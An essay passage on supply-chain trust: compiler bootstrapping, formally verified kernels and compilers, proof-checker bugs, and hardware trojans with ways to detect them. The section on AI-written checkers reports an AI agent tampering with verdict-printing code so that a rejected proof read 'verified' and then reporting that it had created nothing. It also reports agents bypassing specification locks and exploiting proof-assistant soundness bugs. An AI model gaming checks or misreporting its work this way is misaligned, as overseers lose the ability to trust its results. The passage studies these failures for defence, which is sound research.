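Rebuilders usually download the same ready-made compiler, which was built with an earlier compiler, and so on back to the bootstrap seed. If the seed is infected, they can all produce the same infected result. The developers of GNU Guix, another Linux distribution, have tried to make the seed small enough for a person to read. Their seed once held about 250 megabytes of binaries. In 2023, GNU Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* announced a collection of more than 22,000 packages whose chain of builds starts from a 357-byte program.

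This program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits, each standing for one byte, and writes those bytes to a file, ignoring any comments. Its own source is a text file that lists its 357 bytes in hexadecimal, with comments beside them. Running hex0 on that file produces another copy of hex0, which would prove little by itself. But the GNU Guix manual shows that two common text tools can do the same conversion, and a patient person could do it by hand with the processor's manual. The developers therefore count the binary as source code.

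Each new tool then accepts a slightly more convenient language than the tools before it. Nieuwenhuizen (2022) lists the early tools in the order in which Guix builds them on ordinary PC processors. The main steps are:

| Tool | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| hex0 | turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| kaem | runs a list of commands, so that nobody has to type them |
| hex1 | lets code refer to another place in the program by a one-character label |
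| catm | joins files together |
| hex2 | allows longer labels |
| M0 | lets programmers write short names in place of numeric instructions |
| cc_x86 | compiles a small part of the C language |
| M1 and M2-Planet | M1 is a better version of M0, and M2-Planet compiles a larger part of C |
| GNU Mes | runs programs in the language Scheme, including a C compiler |

The build continues from GNU Mes through more conventional C compilers, including tcc and old versions of GCC, to a modern GCC, which builds the rest of the system.

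The 357-byte seed is only a small part of the trusted computing base. The tools run on an operating system kernel that somebody else compiled, and the kernel could alter any file they write. Guix also runs its build recipes with a prebuilt copy of Guile, which is about 25 megabytes. The processor and its firmware must be trusted too. People also have to review the source code of every tool in the chain, which is far longer than the seed. The developers of the earliest stages hope eventually to run them without an operating system, which would remove the need to trust the kernel but not the processor.

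### The tampered strip

The infected `strip` in Malka and colleagues' NixOS experiment gets past double-compiling if the reviewer changes only the compiler, because the suspect binary and stage 2 still match when both contain the same malicious code. This is consistent with Wheeler's proof, which assumes that nothing in the reviewer's setup tampers with the result, but it shows how easily a reviewer could break that assumption without noticing.

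Rebuilders who start from the same seed have the same problem, because they all run the infected `strip` and get the same infected files. The nixpkgs measurements couldn't have revealed such an attack, because Malka and colleagues (2025) downloaded each package's build tools from NixOS's own servers and rebuilt only the package itself. Their results show how consistently the tools behave, but infected tools can also be perfectly consistent.

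A reviewer could catch the infection by treating `strip` as part of the compiler under test. Wheeler's method can cover assemblers, libraries and other tools if the reviewer has their source and an independent way to build them. The second build would then have to use a `strip` with a different history, or none until it had compiled a clean one.

This attack hid in a prebuilt `strip`, which Guix's 357-byte seed doesn't contain. Guix builds its first copy from source, using tools that were also built from source. An attacker would have to move the infection into something that is still prebuilt, such as Guile or the kernel. An infected kernel could detect when a build writes a file named `strip` and add the malicious code to it. A reviewer could catch this by repeating the whole bootstrap under an unrelated kernel, preferably on a different manufacturer's processor, and comparing the finished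 files.

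## Mathematical proof and the code that still has to be trusted

Rebuilding P tells A's company that the binary came from the source code it read, but the company may have misunderstood that code. A mathematical proof can replace much of the reading. It requires three things:

- A specification, which states exactly what the program must do.
- A proof that the program does this for every possible input.
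- A proof checker, a program that confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic.

B's company can write both P and the proof, even if it wants to cheat, because the checker rejects a proof with an invalid step. A's company then has to read the specification, which is usually simpler than P, and trust the checker instead of B's company.

### A proof small enough to check by hand

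Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives an example from SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy every condition in a list. When a solver finds a solution, anyone can test it. When it answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no solution exists, there is nothing to test. Security tools often depend on an "unsatisfiable" answer, for example to show that no input can break a rule. A solver can therefore supply a certificate, a proof that its answer is right.

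Suppose x and y can each be true or false, and a solver reports that these four conditions cannot all hold:

```
1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y
```

Its certificate has two more lines, each naming the lines it depends on:

```
5. x                 (from 1 and 2)
6. contradiction     (from 5, 3 and 4)
```

To check line 5, suppose x is false. Condition 1 then makes y true, which breaks condition 2, so x must be true. For line 6, x is true, so condition 3 makes y true, which breaks condition 4. The solver was therefore right, even if the people who wrote it were dishonest. In practice, certificates can run to several gigabytes, but many consist entirely of steps like these.

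A checker that skips part of this routine can accept a forged proof. Philipp found that lrat-check, an existing checker, accepted a final line whose listed reasons led to no contradiction, and even one that listed no reasons. It therefore accepted a "proof" that "x or y" and "not x or y" cannot both hold, although both hold whenever y is true.

### seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof

An operating system's kernel has full control of the machine, so an error there can undermine every program above it. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof for a complete kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which spells out individual processor instructions. The proof took 200,000 lines.

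Klein and colleagues first proved that a detailed design follows an abstract specification, and then that the C code follows the design. In each proof, they showed that every step the more detailed version can take corresponds to a step the more abstract one permits. The proofs cover any behavior by programs running on the kernel, including malicious behavior. If the proofs' assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop.

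In 2009 those assumptions included a correct C compiler. On some processors the project has since removed it from the list by using automatic tools to prove that the binary matches the C code. These are the main items in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- About 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version are correct, and so are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- The hardware works as the model predicts and nobody has tampered with it.
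- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or behave properly.
- The developers' partly informal argument about how the kernel reaches its own memory is complete.
- Secrets leak only through channels in the model, which leaves out timing.
- The axioms of the logic are consistent, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked this proof correctly.

The second item covers the chip's designer, the foundry and everyone who handled the chip afterward. The proof gives A no evidence about any of them.

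### CompCert and CakeML

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved most of it correct with the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. According to CompCert's manual, the theorem says that for every source program the compiler accepts, the compiled code behaves only in ways the source allows. The compiler translates a program in 15 passes, each with its own proof. In 2009 the Coq files had 42,000 lines, of which 14% defined the compiler's algorithms and 76% proved them correct. The proofs now cover about 90% of the algorithms, but not the early processing of the source text or the final assembly and linking. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use on a flight computer for ATR passenger aircraft.

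The best-known test of CompCert came from Yang and colleagues in 2011. They wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, and used it to compare 11 compilers. They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which is mild evidence for the independence that double-compiling relies on.

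CompCert's errors lay outside its proofs. Six wrong-code bugs were in the unverified front end, which reads the source. One of them made the compiled program treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from a formal model of the processor that lacked a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler rejected those instructions, so they did no harm. After the developers extended the verified part, Yang and colleagues tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. The difference between CompCert and unverified compilers later narrowed. In a subsequent trial, a million random programs exposed no errors in CompCert, GCC or Clang, another widely used compiler.

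Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined the bugs found since then. None was in a verified part, and most were in the code that expands and prints the final instructions. One variant of CompCert, for example, printed the instruction "nand" as "and". Monniaux and Boulmé also described wrong entries in the formal list of which storage locations an instruction overwrites. These entries were harmless, but a developer could have added a common optimization, proved it correct, and obtained a compiler that generated wrong code.

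*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) lists what CompCert's users still have to trust. The list includes the front end, the code that expands instructions, Coq's logic, the formal definition of C, compatibility with libraries built by other compilers, the tool that translates the Coq definitions into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler. An infected OCaml compiler could therefore put a backdoor into CompCert while every proof remained valid. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (de Oliveira Silva and Quintão Pereira, 2025) makes this objection, pointing out that a compromised binary invalidates all of a verified compiler's guarantees.

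CakeML, a compiler for a language of the same name, goes a long way toward answering it. Its developers produced the compiler's binary inside the proof assistant HOL4, in four steps:

1. They define the compiler as a mathematical function and prove that its output behaves as its input specifies.
2. HOL4 turns this definition into a CakeML program, with a proof that the program computes the function.
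3. HOL4 works out, by logical inference, what the function returns when its input is that program. The answer is a list of bytes, which is the compiler's binary.
4. The theorem from the first step applies to those bytes, so the binary also computes the function.

No ordinary compiler translates CakeML at any stage, so adding code during compilation, as Thompson did, would no longer work. An attacker can still corrupt HOL4, which is itself a program, or alter the bytes after HOL4 has produced them. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project’s Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, says that for some programs the proofs extend down to the hardware. *QED at Large* (2020) describes how Ramana Kumar, one of CakeML's developers, divided what must still be trusted into formal models such as that of the processor, components without a model such as the operating system, and the tools that check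 the proofs.

### When the prover is hostile

Most of the code in a proof assistant helps people find proofs, and only a small part checks them. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the larger part doesn't have to be trusted, because if it produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects that proof. The same applies to a proof written by an AI system or by B's company.

A bug in the checker is more serious. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes a soundness bug as one that lets someone prove a false statement, and from a false statement anything can be proved. Monniaux and Boulmé quote an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, but consider it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit one by accident without noticing. This is reasonable for honest authors, but a hostile one would look for such a bug.

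AI systems have recently found several soundness bugs in Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), Lean's developers fixed one that an OpenAI model had helped to find, and later three more that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of the three to prove a false statement in two different ways. A second checker doesn't always help. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof, reports that Lean accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, a separately written checker, missed the same errors because it shared Lean's blind spots, which made this a common-cause failure.

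Users can also unintentionally increase the amount of code that must be trusted. Lean's `native_decide` command proves a statement by running compiled code. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that a proof using it depends on the whole Lean compiler, and that known compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

### The specification gap

Even a perfect checker confirms only that a program meets its specification. If P's specification requires it to delete its copy of A's data, P can first send another copy elsewhere and still meet the specification. Klein and colleagues anticipate the complaint that a proved program merely has the same bugs as its specification. They accept that the proof doesn't show that the specification describes what users want, but reply that seL4's specification is a third of the size of its C code when both are written in the same notation, and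 that it uses concepts that are easier to reason about.

AI systems that write proofs can exploit such gaps, even when nobody intends them to. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a project in which Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof because of a shortcut in a definition. *AI4SLT* (2026) reports three wrongly stated goals that an AI agent missed in repeated reviews and that a person exposed by constructing counterexamples. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), researchers planted errors in proofs about a game. Both checking methods rejected all 12 invalid proofs, but neither detected errors in the formal description of the game's rules.

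### What Gödel's and Löb's theorems rule out

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a proof system can prove about its own reliability. It applies to any theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If such a theory is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem is more general. Write □S for "the theory proves S". The theorem then says:

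If the theory proves □S → S, it also proves S.

By Löb's theorem, the theory can prove "if S has a proof, S is true" only for statements S that it already proves. Gödel's result follows when S is a contradiction. The implication then means that the theory proves no contradiction, so a theory that proved its own consistency would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

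Despite both theorems, people can still prove programs correct, and can even prove that a checker's code follows the rules of its own logic. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a project that did this in Coq for a large part of Coq's own checker. Proving that the rules are consistent is a separate task. Mathematicians have done this for Coq's core using set theory with additional axioms about very large infinite sets, but those axioms need support of their own.

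*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* shows that, for many safety claims, a theory only has to be consistent for the claims it proves to be true. Suppose a theory proves that a program P never breaks a certain rule, but the claim is false. Then there is an input that makes P break the rule after a finite number of steps. Running P that far is a finite calculation, so the theory can also prove that P breaks the rule. The theory then proves both a statement and its negation, which a consistent theory cannot do.

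Relying on a logic's consistency means relying on mathematics rather than on anyone's intentions. A corrupted proof checker can approve itself, just as an infected compiler can reproduce itself. This practical problem with self-checking systems is unrelated to Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Philipp tested how far proof can replace trust in authors by having AI agents write everything. The agents, mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5, produced 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust code. Philipp assumed any agent might make mistakes or cheat to get a passing result. A person chose what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or proofs.

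The project built programs that check solvers' certificates. For most kinds of certificate, agents wrote one checker in Isabelle, with a proof that it accepts only true claims, and a faster one in Rust. They verified the Rust checkers with Verus, which turns questions about a program into queries for the solver z3. This was circular, because the checkers were supposed to remove the need to trust z3. Philipp therefore had the checkers examine a certificate for every answer z3 gave during their verification. The Isabelle checkers don't depend on Verus.

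The checkers certified all 3,726 z3 queries from 20 software packages. Three of the packages were the Rust checkers and the rest were Philipp's own examples, so this is weak evidence about other people's code. The project also covered clingo, a solver that searches for solutions to sets of logical rules. Of 15,693 clingo runs, 15,662 gave proofs that both checkers accepted, and the other 31 produced no valid proof.

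The work exposed wrong "unsatisfiable" answers in established solvers, including z3, clasp (the solving engine inside clingo), Boolector and Bitwuzla. In one case z3 had to find a set B of numbers from 0 to 3 that contains 0 and has four members when combined with itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} works, but z3 reported that no such set exists. The tools that compare seL4's binary with its C code also include z3, though Philipp found its errors only in problems about sets and under two unusual settings. Another solver, Sundance, gave a valid proof for the wrong problem because it included a condition that the user had withdrawn, so a checker has to read the original question itself.

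Philipp then planted defects to see which ones would get through:

| Planted defect | Tried | Passed at first |
|---|---|---|
| False proof of unsatisfiability | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty translation of a program into solver queries | 39 | 0 |
| Change to an approved specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden command to skip a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that checks nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Change to the code that prints the verdict | 3 | 3 |

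The verified checkers stopped every attack on them, but the ordinary tools that enforced the project's rules leaked in six places:

- Agents could not change an approved specification with their editing tools, but could do so with shell commands.
- The scanner for skipped proofs ignored some types of file.
- It also missed a forbidden command split across two lines.
- Nothing detected empty tests.
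- No rule required agents to run the program that checked the translations.
- Nothing protected the code that printed the verdict.

An AI attacker found the last of these. The attacker changed the code so that a checker could print "verified" for a proof the checker had rejected, then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp fixed all six leaks, and the planted defects no longer passed, but the fixes were written with those defects in mind. The enforcement tools also still ran under the agents' user account, so an agent could tamper with them.

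Philipp lists what remains trusted:

- Isabelle's proof checker, its code generator, and the compilers for both sets of checkers.
- The part of Verus that reads Rust programs, which has three known soundness bugs, and its standard library.
- The parsers that read input files, and the code that prints verdicts.
- The step that prepares rules for clingo.
- The specifications and their Rust copies, about 5,100 lines in all.
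- The tools that enforce the rules.

The specifications don't rule out a backdoor. They require a checker to accept only true claims, but don't forbid it from sending a copy of its input elsewhere. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agents that wrote the code, so both may miss the same errors.

Philipp excludes attacks on the operating system, the build machine and the hardware. Proof can extend partway into the hardware. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's design meets a specification of about 700 lines, so that users no longer have to trust the design. They must still trust the specification, the models of memory and the outside world, the proof checker, and the program that writes the proved design out in a hardware description language. The proof does not cover the foundry's work of turning that text into a chip.

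## Hardware trojans: malicious circuits that pass testing

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip. If a chip contains one, a program running on it can leak a user's data even though the program's source code is clean and every proof about it is valid, because those proofs assume that the chip carries out instructions correctly.

### Where someone could alter a chip

Many people handle a chip or its design files before it reaches B's company:

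| Point in the supply chain | Who could make a change | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design blocks | the block's supplier, or one of its engineers | hide extra logic in the hardware description |
| Design software | the software's maker, or someone who has infected it | add logic while converting the description into a netlist or layout |
| Layout | the design company's staff, or a contractor | add circuits while knowing what each part of the chip does |
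| Foundry | engineers who can reach the layout files or masks | add circuits in empty spaces, or alter existing transistors |
| Packaging and testing | the packaging plant's staff | swap the chip, or pass one that should fail |
| Shipping and assembly | distributors, couriers and computer makers | supply a counterfeit, or add a part to the circuit board |

Infected design software, which *DELTA* (2022) lists as one way to insert a trojan, is the hardware counterpart of Thompson's compiler. A trojan added at the foundry faces fewer checks, because designers do most of their verification before they send the layout there. But a foundry engineer adding one sees only the shapes of transistors and wires, and must work out which ones matter.

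### Triggers and payloads

Most trojans have a payload and a trigger. The payload does the damage, for example by leaking a key, corrupting a result or giving a program privileges it shouldn't have. The trigger keeps the payload inactive until some rare condition occurs, so the chip behaves normally during testing.

Factory tests are poorly suited to finding a trigger. Engineers choose test inputs that exercise the gates in the design and reveal manufacturing defects. A trojan added at the foundry isn't in the design, so none of the tests target it.

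Testers could try every possible input instead, but there are too many. Suppose a trojan fires when one particular 64-bit number appears on a group of 64 wires. At a billion numbers a second, trying all of them would take

2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 1.84 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

A full day of testing at that speed would have about a 1 in 210,000 chance of finding the right number. The attacker knows the number and needs one try. A thousand test machines would cut the 585 years to about seven months, but the attacker could offset that by making the trigger ten bits longer. Testing every value of a 32-bit trigger would take about four seconds.

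A trigger can also depend on what the chip did earlier, which makes exhaustive testing infeasible. King, Tucek and colleagues calculate in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008) that the registers and caches alone give a modest processor at least 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² possible states.

### A processor with a hidden mode

King and colleagues wanted to know how much circuitry an attacker would need to take over a whole computer. They modified Leon3, a processor whose hardware description is public, implemented it on a reprogrammable chip, and ran Linux on it.

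The trojan adds a hidden mode in which the processor runs instructions that other software can't see. The attacker sends the computer an unsolicited network packet. The operating system inspects the packet before discarding it, and the bytes passing through the processor set off the trigger. The processor then copies the rest of the packet into a reserved part of its cache and runs it as hidden firmware. This firmware watches the login program and accepts the password "letmein" for any account. It removes itself after one successful login.

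The hidden mode added 1,341 gates to a processor of nearly 1.8 million, an increase of about 0.08%. A simpler trojan added 959 gates. When it detected a chosen sequence of bytes, it let any program read or change all of the computer's memory.

King and colleagues argue that their processor would pass factory tests because a tester is very unlikely to supply the trigger, but they didn't run those tests. They used their design tools to confirm that the extra gates didn't lower the processor's maximum speed. Leaving the login backdoor on permanently slowed programs by 13% on average, which an alert user might notice. Using it once and then switching it off caused almost no slowdown beyond the work of the break-in.

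This trojan took up 117 lines of code in the hardware description. A reviewer could find those lines, and they should cause a proof like the one *Granite* describes, that the design meets its specification, to fail. The other two trojans avoid both checks because the attacker makes the change after the description is finished.

### A trojan without extra transistors

Manufacturers control how silicon conducts electricity by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. One type of dopant gives a region extra electrons and another leaves it short of them, and a transistor needs the right type in each region. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), an extended version of a 2013 paper, showed that swapping the types in a few places, without adding transistors or wires, can make a circuit output a constant 1 or 0 whatever its input.

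They applied this to a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to create secret keys, such as the one B uses to sign messages. The last stage of the generator keeps two 128-bit values, a key K and a counter c, and encrypts c with K to produce each 128-bit random number. The trojan fixes every bit of K and all but n bits of c, so anyone who knows the fixed bits needs to try only 2ⁿ possibilities instead of 2¹²⁸. With n = 32, a computer testing a billion possibilities a second would try them all in about four seconds.

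For n = 32, the attacker has to alter 224 one-bit storage circuits, changing four of the 32 transistors in each. The output still looks random to everyone else, because a good encryption method produces results that look unrelated even when its inputs differ in only a few bits. In Becker and colleagues' trial, the output passed NIST's full set of statistical tests for random numbers.

The generator also tests itself whenever it powers on. It feeds a known stream of bits through the circuit and compares a 32-bit checksum of the results with a stored value. An attacker can simulate this test with different fixed bits until the checksum matches, which takes a few billion tries. The sabotaged generator then passes the self-test, which still catches ordinary defects. Intel had left out the usual connections for testing the circuit from outside because an attacker might use them to extract secrets,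 so the self-test was the only functional check.

Becker and colleagues worked with layouts and simulations and didn't manufacture a chip. They expected the change to escape inspection under a microscope, and other researchers later tested this claim. In a second design, they altered part of an encryption circuit so that its power use revealed the secret key to someone who knew what to measure. Standard attacks based on power measurements worked no better on the altered circuit than on the original.

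### A2, a trigger that stores charge

The dopant trojan of the random number generator has no trigger and is always on. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) built a trojan with a very small trigger and had it manufactured. A conventional trigger that counts events needs a lot of digital logic, so they replaced the counter with a capacitor, which stores electric charge.

The attacker picks a wire that ordinary programs rarely switch. Each time the wire switches, a small capacitor that has been charged to the supply voltage shares its charge with a larger one. If the larger capacitor is at voltage V, its voltage rises by

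ΔV = C_small × (V_supply − V) ÷ (C_small + C_large)

where the Cs are the capacitors' sizes. If the larger capacitor is nine times the size of the smaller, for example, each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and the voltage passes half the supply after seven switches. Charge also leaks away all the time, so the voltage reaches the trigger's threshold only if the switches come in quick succession. On the manufactured chips, the trigger needed an average of about 7 to 14 switches, depending on its version and the switching speed.

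Yang and colleagues put A2 into the OR1200, another processor with a public design, and used a wire that signals division by zero as the trigger. An ordinary program attacks by dividing by zero hundreds of times in a tight loop, and the trojan then sets the bit that records whether the program has full control of the machine. A second version requires a program to alternate rapidly between signed and unsigned divisions, which is even less likely to happen by accident.

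The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100°C. The trigger covered about six millionths of the chip's area. It used at most half a microwatt, while the processor used 16 to 24 milliwatts on ordinary programs. It delayed the wire it was attached to by 1.2 trillionths of a second, far too little to show up in normal measurements.

A2 evades testing differently from a 64-bit trigger. A tester may well try a division by zero, but it has no visible effect, and the charge it adds leaks away within millionths of a second. Simulation before manufacture doesn't help much either, because digital simulators ignore stored charge, and simulating a whole processor at the electrical level for thousands of steps would take too long. Yang and colleagues ran five ordinary programs at all six temperatures, and none set off the trojan. A chip maker would run far more programs,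 but that would help only if one of them happened to switch the wire rapidly.

### Designers against attackers

A2 fits into the empty spaces in a chip's layout, so designers could try to leave none. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a contest that tested this defense. Fourteen teams registered, and four, with 23 designers in all, qualified. Three experts attacked their layouts.

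The organizers supplied layouts for six encryption circuits, in an academic version of a modern manufacturing process. Defenders could rearrange a layout as long as the circuit still did the same job at the required speed and the layout could still be manufactured under the process's rules. They couldn't fill gaps with inactive cells, because an attacker could remove them. Most defenders shrank the chip, packed its components closer together and filled the gaps with working parts.

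The attackers played the role of foundry engineers. They used a standard tool for making late layout changes to insert 36 trojans, six for each circuit, which leaked secrets, corrupted results or wasted power. In its most aggressive setting, their method removed components the circuit could do without, then moved others to make room.

The defenses made insertion much harder. The winning team eliminated every gap of 20 or more adjacent free positions from one especially sparse layout, and the gentler attacks on it failed. The aggressive attack still inserted a trojan there that leaked secret data, without breaking any manufacturing rule. But only 1 of 108 attempts against the top three teams' final layouts produced a layout with no violations. Although the attackers got every trojan into every layout, a foundry probably couldn't have manufactured most of the results.

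After the contest, the attackers improved their methods for several more months. They then got 18 of the 108 through with no violations, and estimated that manual repairs would raise the share to 84%. I read the 84% as an upper estimate of their success, because it includes layouts they judged repairable after trying some repairs, and because the defenders had no chance to respond to the new methods. The result still refutes earlier claims that a layout can be crowded enough to leave no room for a trojan.

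The contest used only layout files, and nobody manufactured the chips. The attackers didn't design their trojans to pass testing, so some might have failed an ordinary factory test. The attackers also received a list of the registers holding secret data, which real foundry engineers would have to work out themselves.

### Side channels and monitors

A dormant trojan still draws a little power and may slow a signal slightly. Engineers can compare these physical traces, called side channels, with those of a "golden chip" known to be clean. According to Becker and colleagues, these methods typically miss a trojan that is more than a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the chip's design. King and colleagues' trojans are large enough that such methods might detect them, but A2's trigger is far below that limit.

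*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) lists variation between chips and measurement noise among the main weaknesses of side-channel methods. Another problem is finding a golden chip, a trojan-free chip to use as a reference. If the foundry is under suspicion, its other chips can't serve as the reference, so a clean one would have to come from somewhere else. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) presents a method that needs no reference chip, but it is aimed at trojans that are always active.

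Another approach is to monitor a chip while it runs. *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) tests a monitor that computes short check codes from blocks of data, which usually change if the data does. Its trials covered 10,000 random trojan activations and 10,000 runs with no activation. Unaltered data always gives the same code, so the monitor raises no false alarms, but it can miss a change that leaves the code the same. The version using 16-bit blocks unexpectedly missed more activations than those using 8-bit and 32-bit blocks.

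Yang and colleagues think that some kind of run-time monitor is the best hope against A2. But if the same foundry makes the monitor, the foundry can sabotage it too.

### Waking a dormant trojan

Testers can also try to set off the trigger themselves. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, do this for processors that a customer buys ready-made, without access to the design. They simulate a different processor, whose design is public, running ordinary programs to find which internal events are rare. A language model then writes test programs meant to cause those events. Processors with the same instruction set share many rare events, so these programs should also cause rare events in the purchased processor.

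Hasan and colleagues wrote their programs for one open-source processor and tried them on two others. These are the results for the rarest group, signals that were in their less common state, or changed, at most 5% of the time:

| Processor and part | Rare events | Triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Marocchino, instruction fetching | 78 | 79% |
| Marocchino, instruction decoding | 21 | 100% |
| Marocchino, arithmetic | 12 | 92% |
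| Marocchino, memory access | 107 | 79% |
| Marocchino, control | 86 | 86% |
| PicoRV32, whole processor | 101 | 85% |

For triggers that need a combination of events, coverage on Marocchino ranged from about 60% for instruction fetching to nearly 100% for decoding and arithmetic.

These rates measure how often a test caused an event, which is easier than detecting a trojan. To detect one, the tester must also notice what the payload does, and most programs run the same way whether or not they have been given extra privileges. The threshold is also generous, since an event that occurs 5% of the time is common compared with the appearance of one particular 64-bit number. The selection excluded signals that never changed in the initial simulation, and an attacker might prefer those. Both processors were simulations of public designs, so the rates for commercial chips are unknown. I think the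 method would be useful against a careless attacker but would give little assurance against one who can use a long secret number as the trigger.

### The public record

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. The closest public case I know of is from 2012, when Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported an undocumented way into a chip sold for military use. The manufacturer, Microsemi, replied that this was an internal test feature and was disabled in the chips it shipped. An outsider would have trouble telling a leftover test feature from a deliberate backdoor.

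People have tampered with equipment in other ways. King and colleagues recall that Soviet agents modified typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow to copy what the staff typed, and that Apple shipped some iPods with a virus in 2006. None of their examples involved a malicious circuit inside a chip. Counterfeit chips also reach sensitive equipment. In 2010 US prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling fake chips, many of them meant for uses such as train brakes and missile control systems.

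In the best-known allegation, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese operatives had planted tiny chips on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. Supermicro later said an outside firm had examined a sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a further article in 2021, which Supermicro also disputed.

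Nobody has publicly shown one of the chips. This weakens the report more than it would weaken a claim about something like A2, because an extra part on a circuit board is a separate object that an owner could find, photograph and remove.

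## Inspecting finished chips

A malicious circuit is physically present on the chip even if no test triggers it. A company that has the layout file can therefore look for one by opening a finished chip, photographing its circuits and comparing the photographs with the file.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

Designers assemble most digital circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do one simple job, such as inverting a signal. A foundry's library has hundreds of types, and the layout file records which type goes where. Filler cells, which contain no logic, occupy the gaps. Someone at the foundry could insert a trojan by putting logic cells where the file has fillers, or by replacing one logic cell with another.

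Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether an inspector would notice. Their method has five steps:

1. Mill away most of the silicon on the back of the chip and remove more with a chemical. The transistors lie beneath the wiring, so they are easiest to reach from the back.
2. Photograph the exposed layer with a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and measures the electrons that come off it. One of the chips took 4,225 pictures.
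3. Stitch the pictures together and line them up with the layout file. Stitching distorts the result slightly, so the software has to correct its perspective as well as its size and angle.
4. Cut out the picture of each cell, using the coordinates in the file.
5. Where the file has a filler, look for vias, the small metal connections that appear as bright dots in a logic cell. Where it has a logic cell, compare the picture with another cell of the same type, and flag any that look different.

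The team had no chips with trojans in them, so it used four ordinary chips that Thorben Moos had designed during his doctoral research. He changed ten cells in each chip's layout file, 40 of 3,410,580 cells in total. His colleagues then had to find the mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing where they were. In each file, four changes imitated a logic cell added in place of a filler, and six imitated a replaced logic cell.

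| Manufacturing process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

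The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometer chip.

The inspected areas were small, however. On the 28-nanometer chip, 36 hours of imaging covered just under one square millimeter. At that rate, imaging a processor of 100 square millimeters would take about five months. Faster scans produce worse images. *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, by Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues, gives scanning times for a chip 1.5 millimeters square that range from 6 seconds to more than 265 hours, depending on the settings. The fastest scans are too blurred to reveal changes.

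Puschner and colleagues don't report the cost of inspecting each chip. A team member told the trade fair COMPAMED that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars, and that the procedure is worth the expense only when someone already has a concrete suspicion.

### Poor pictures or similar cells

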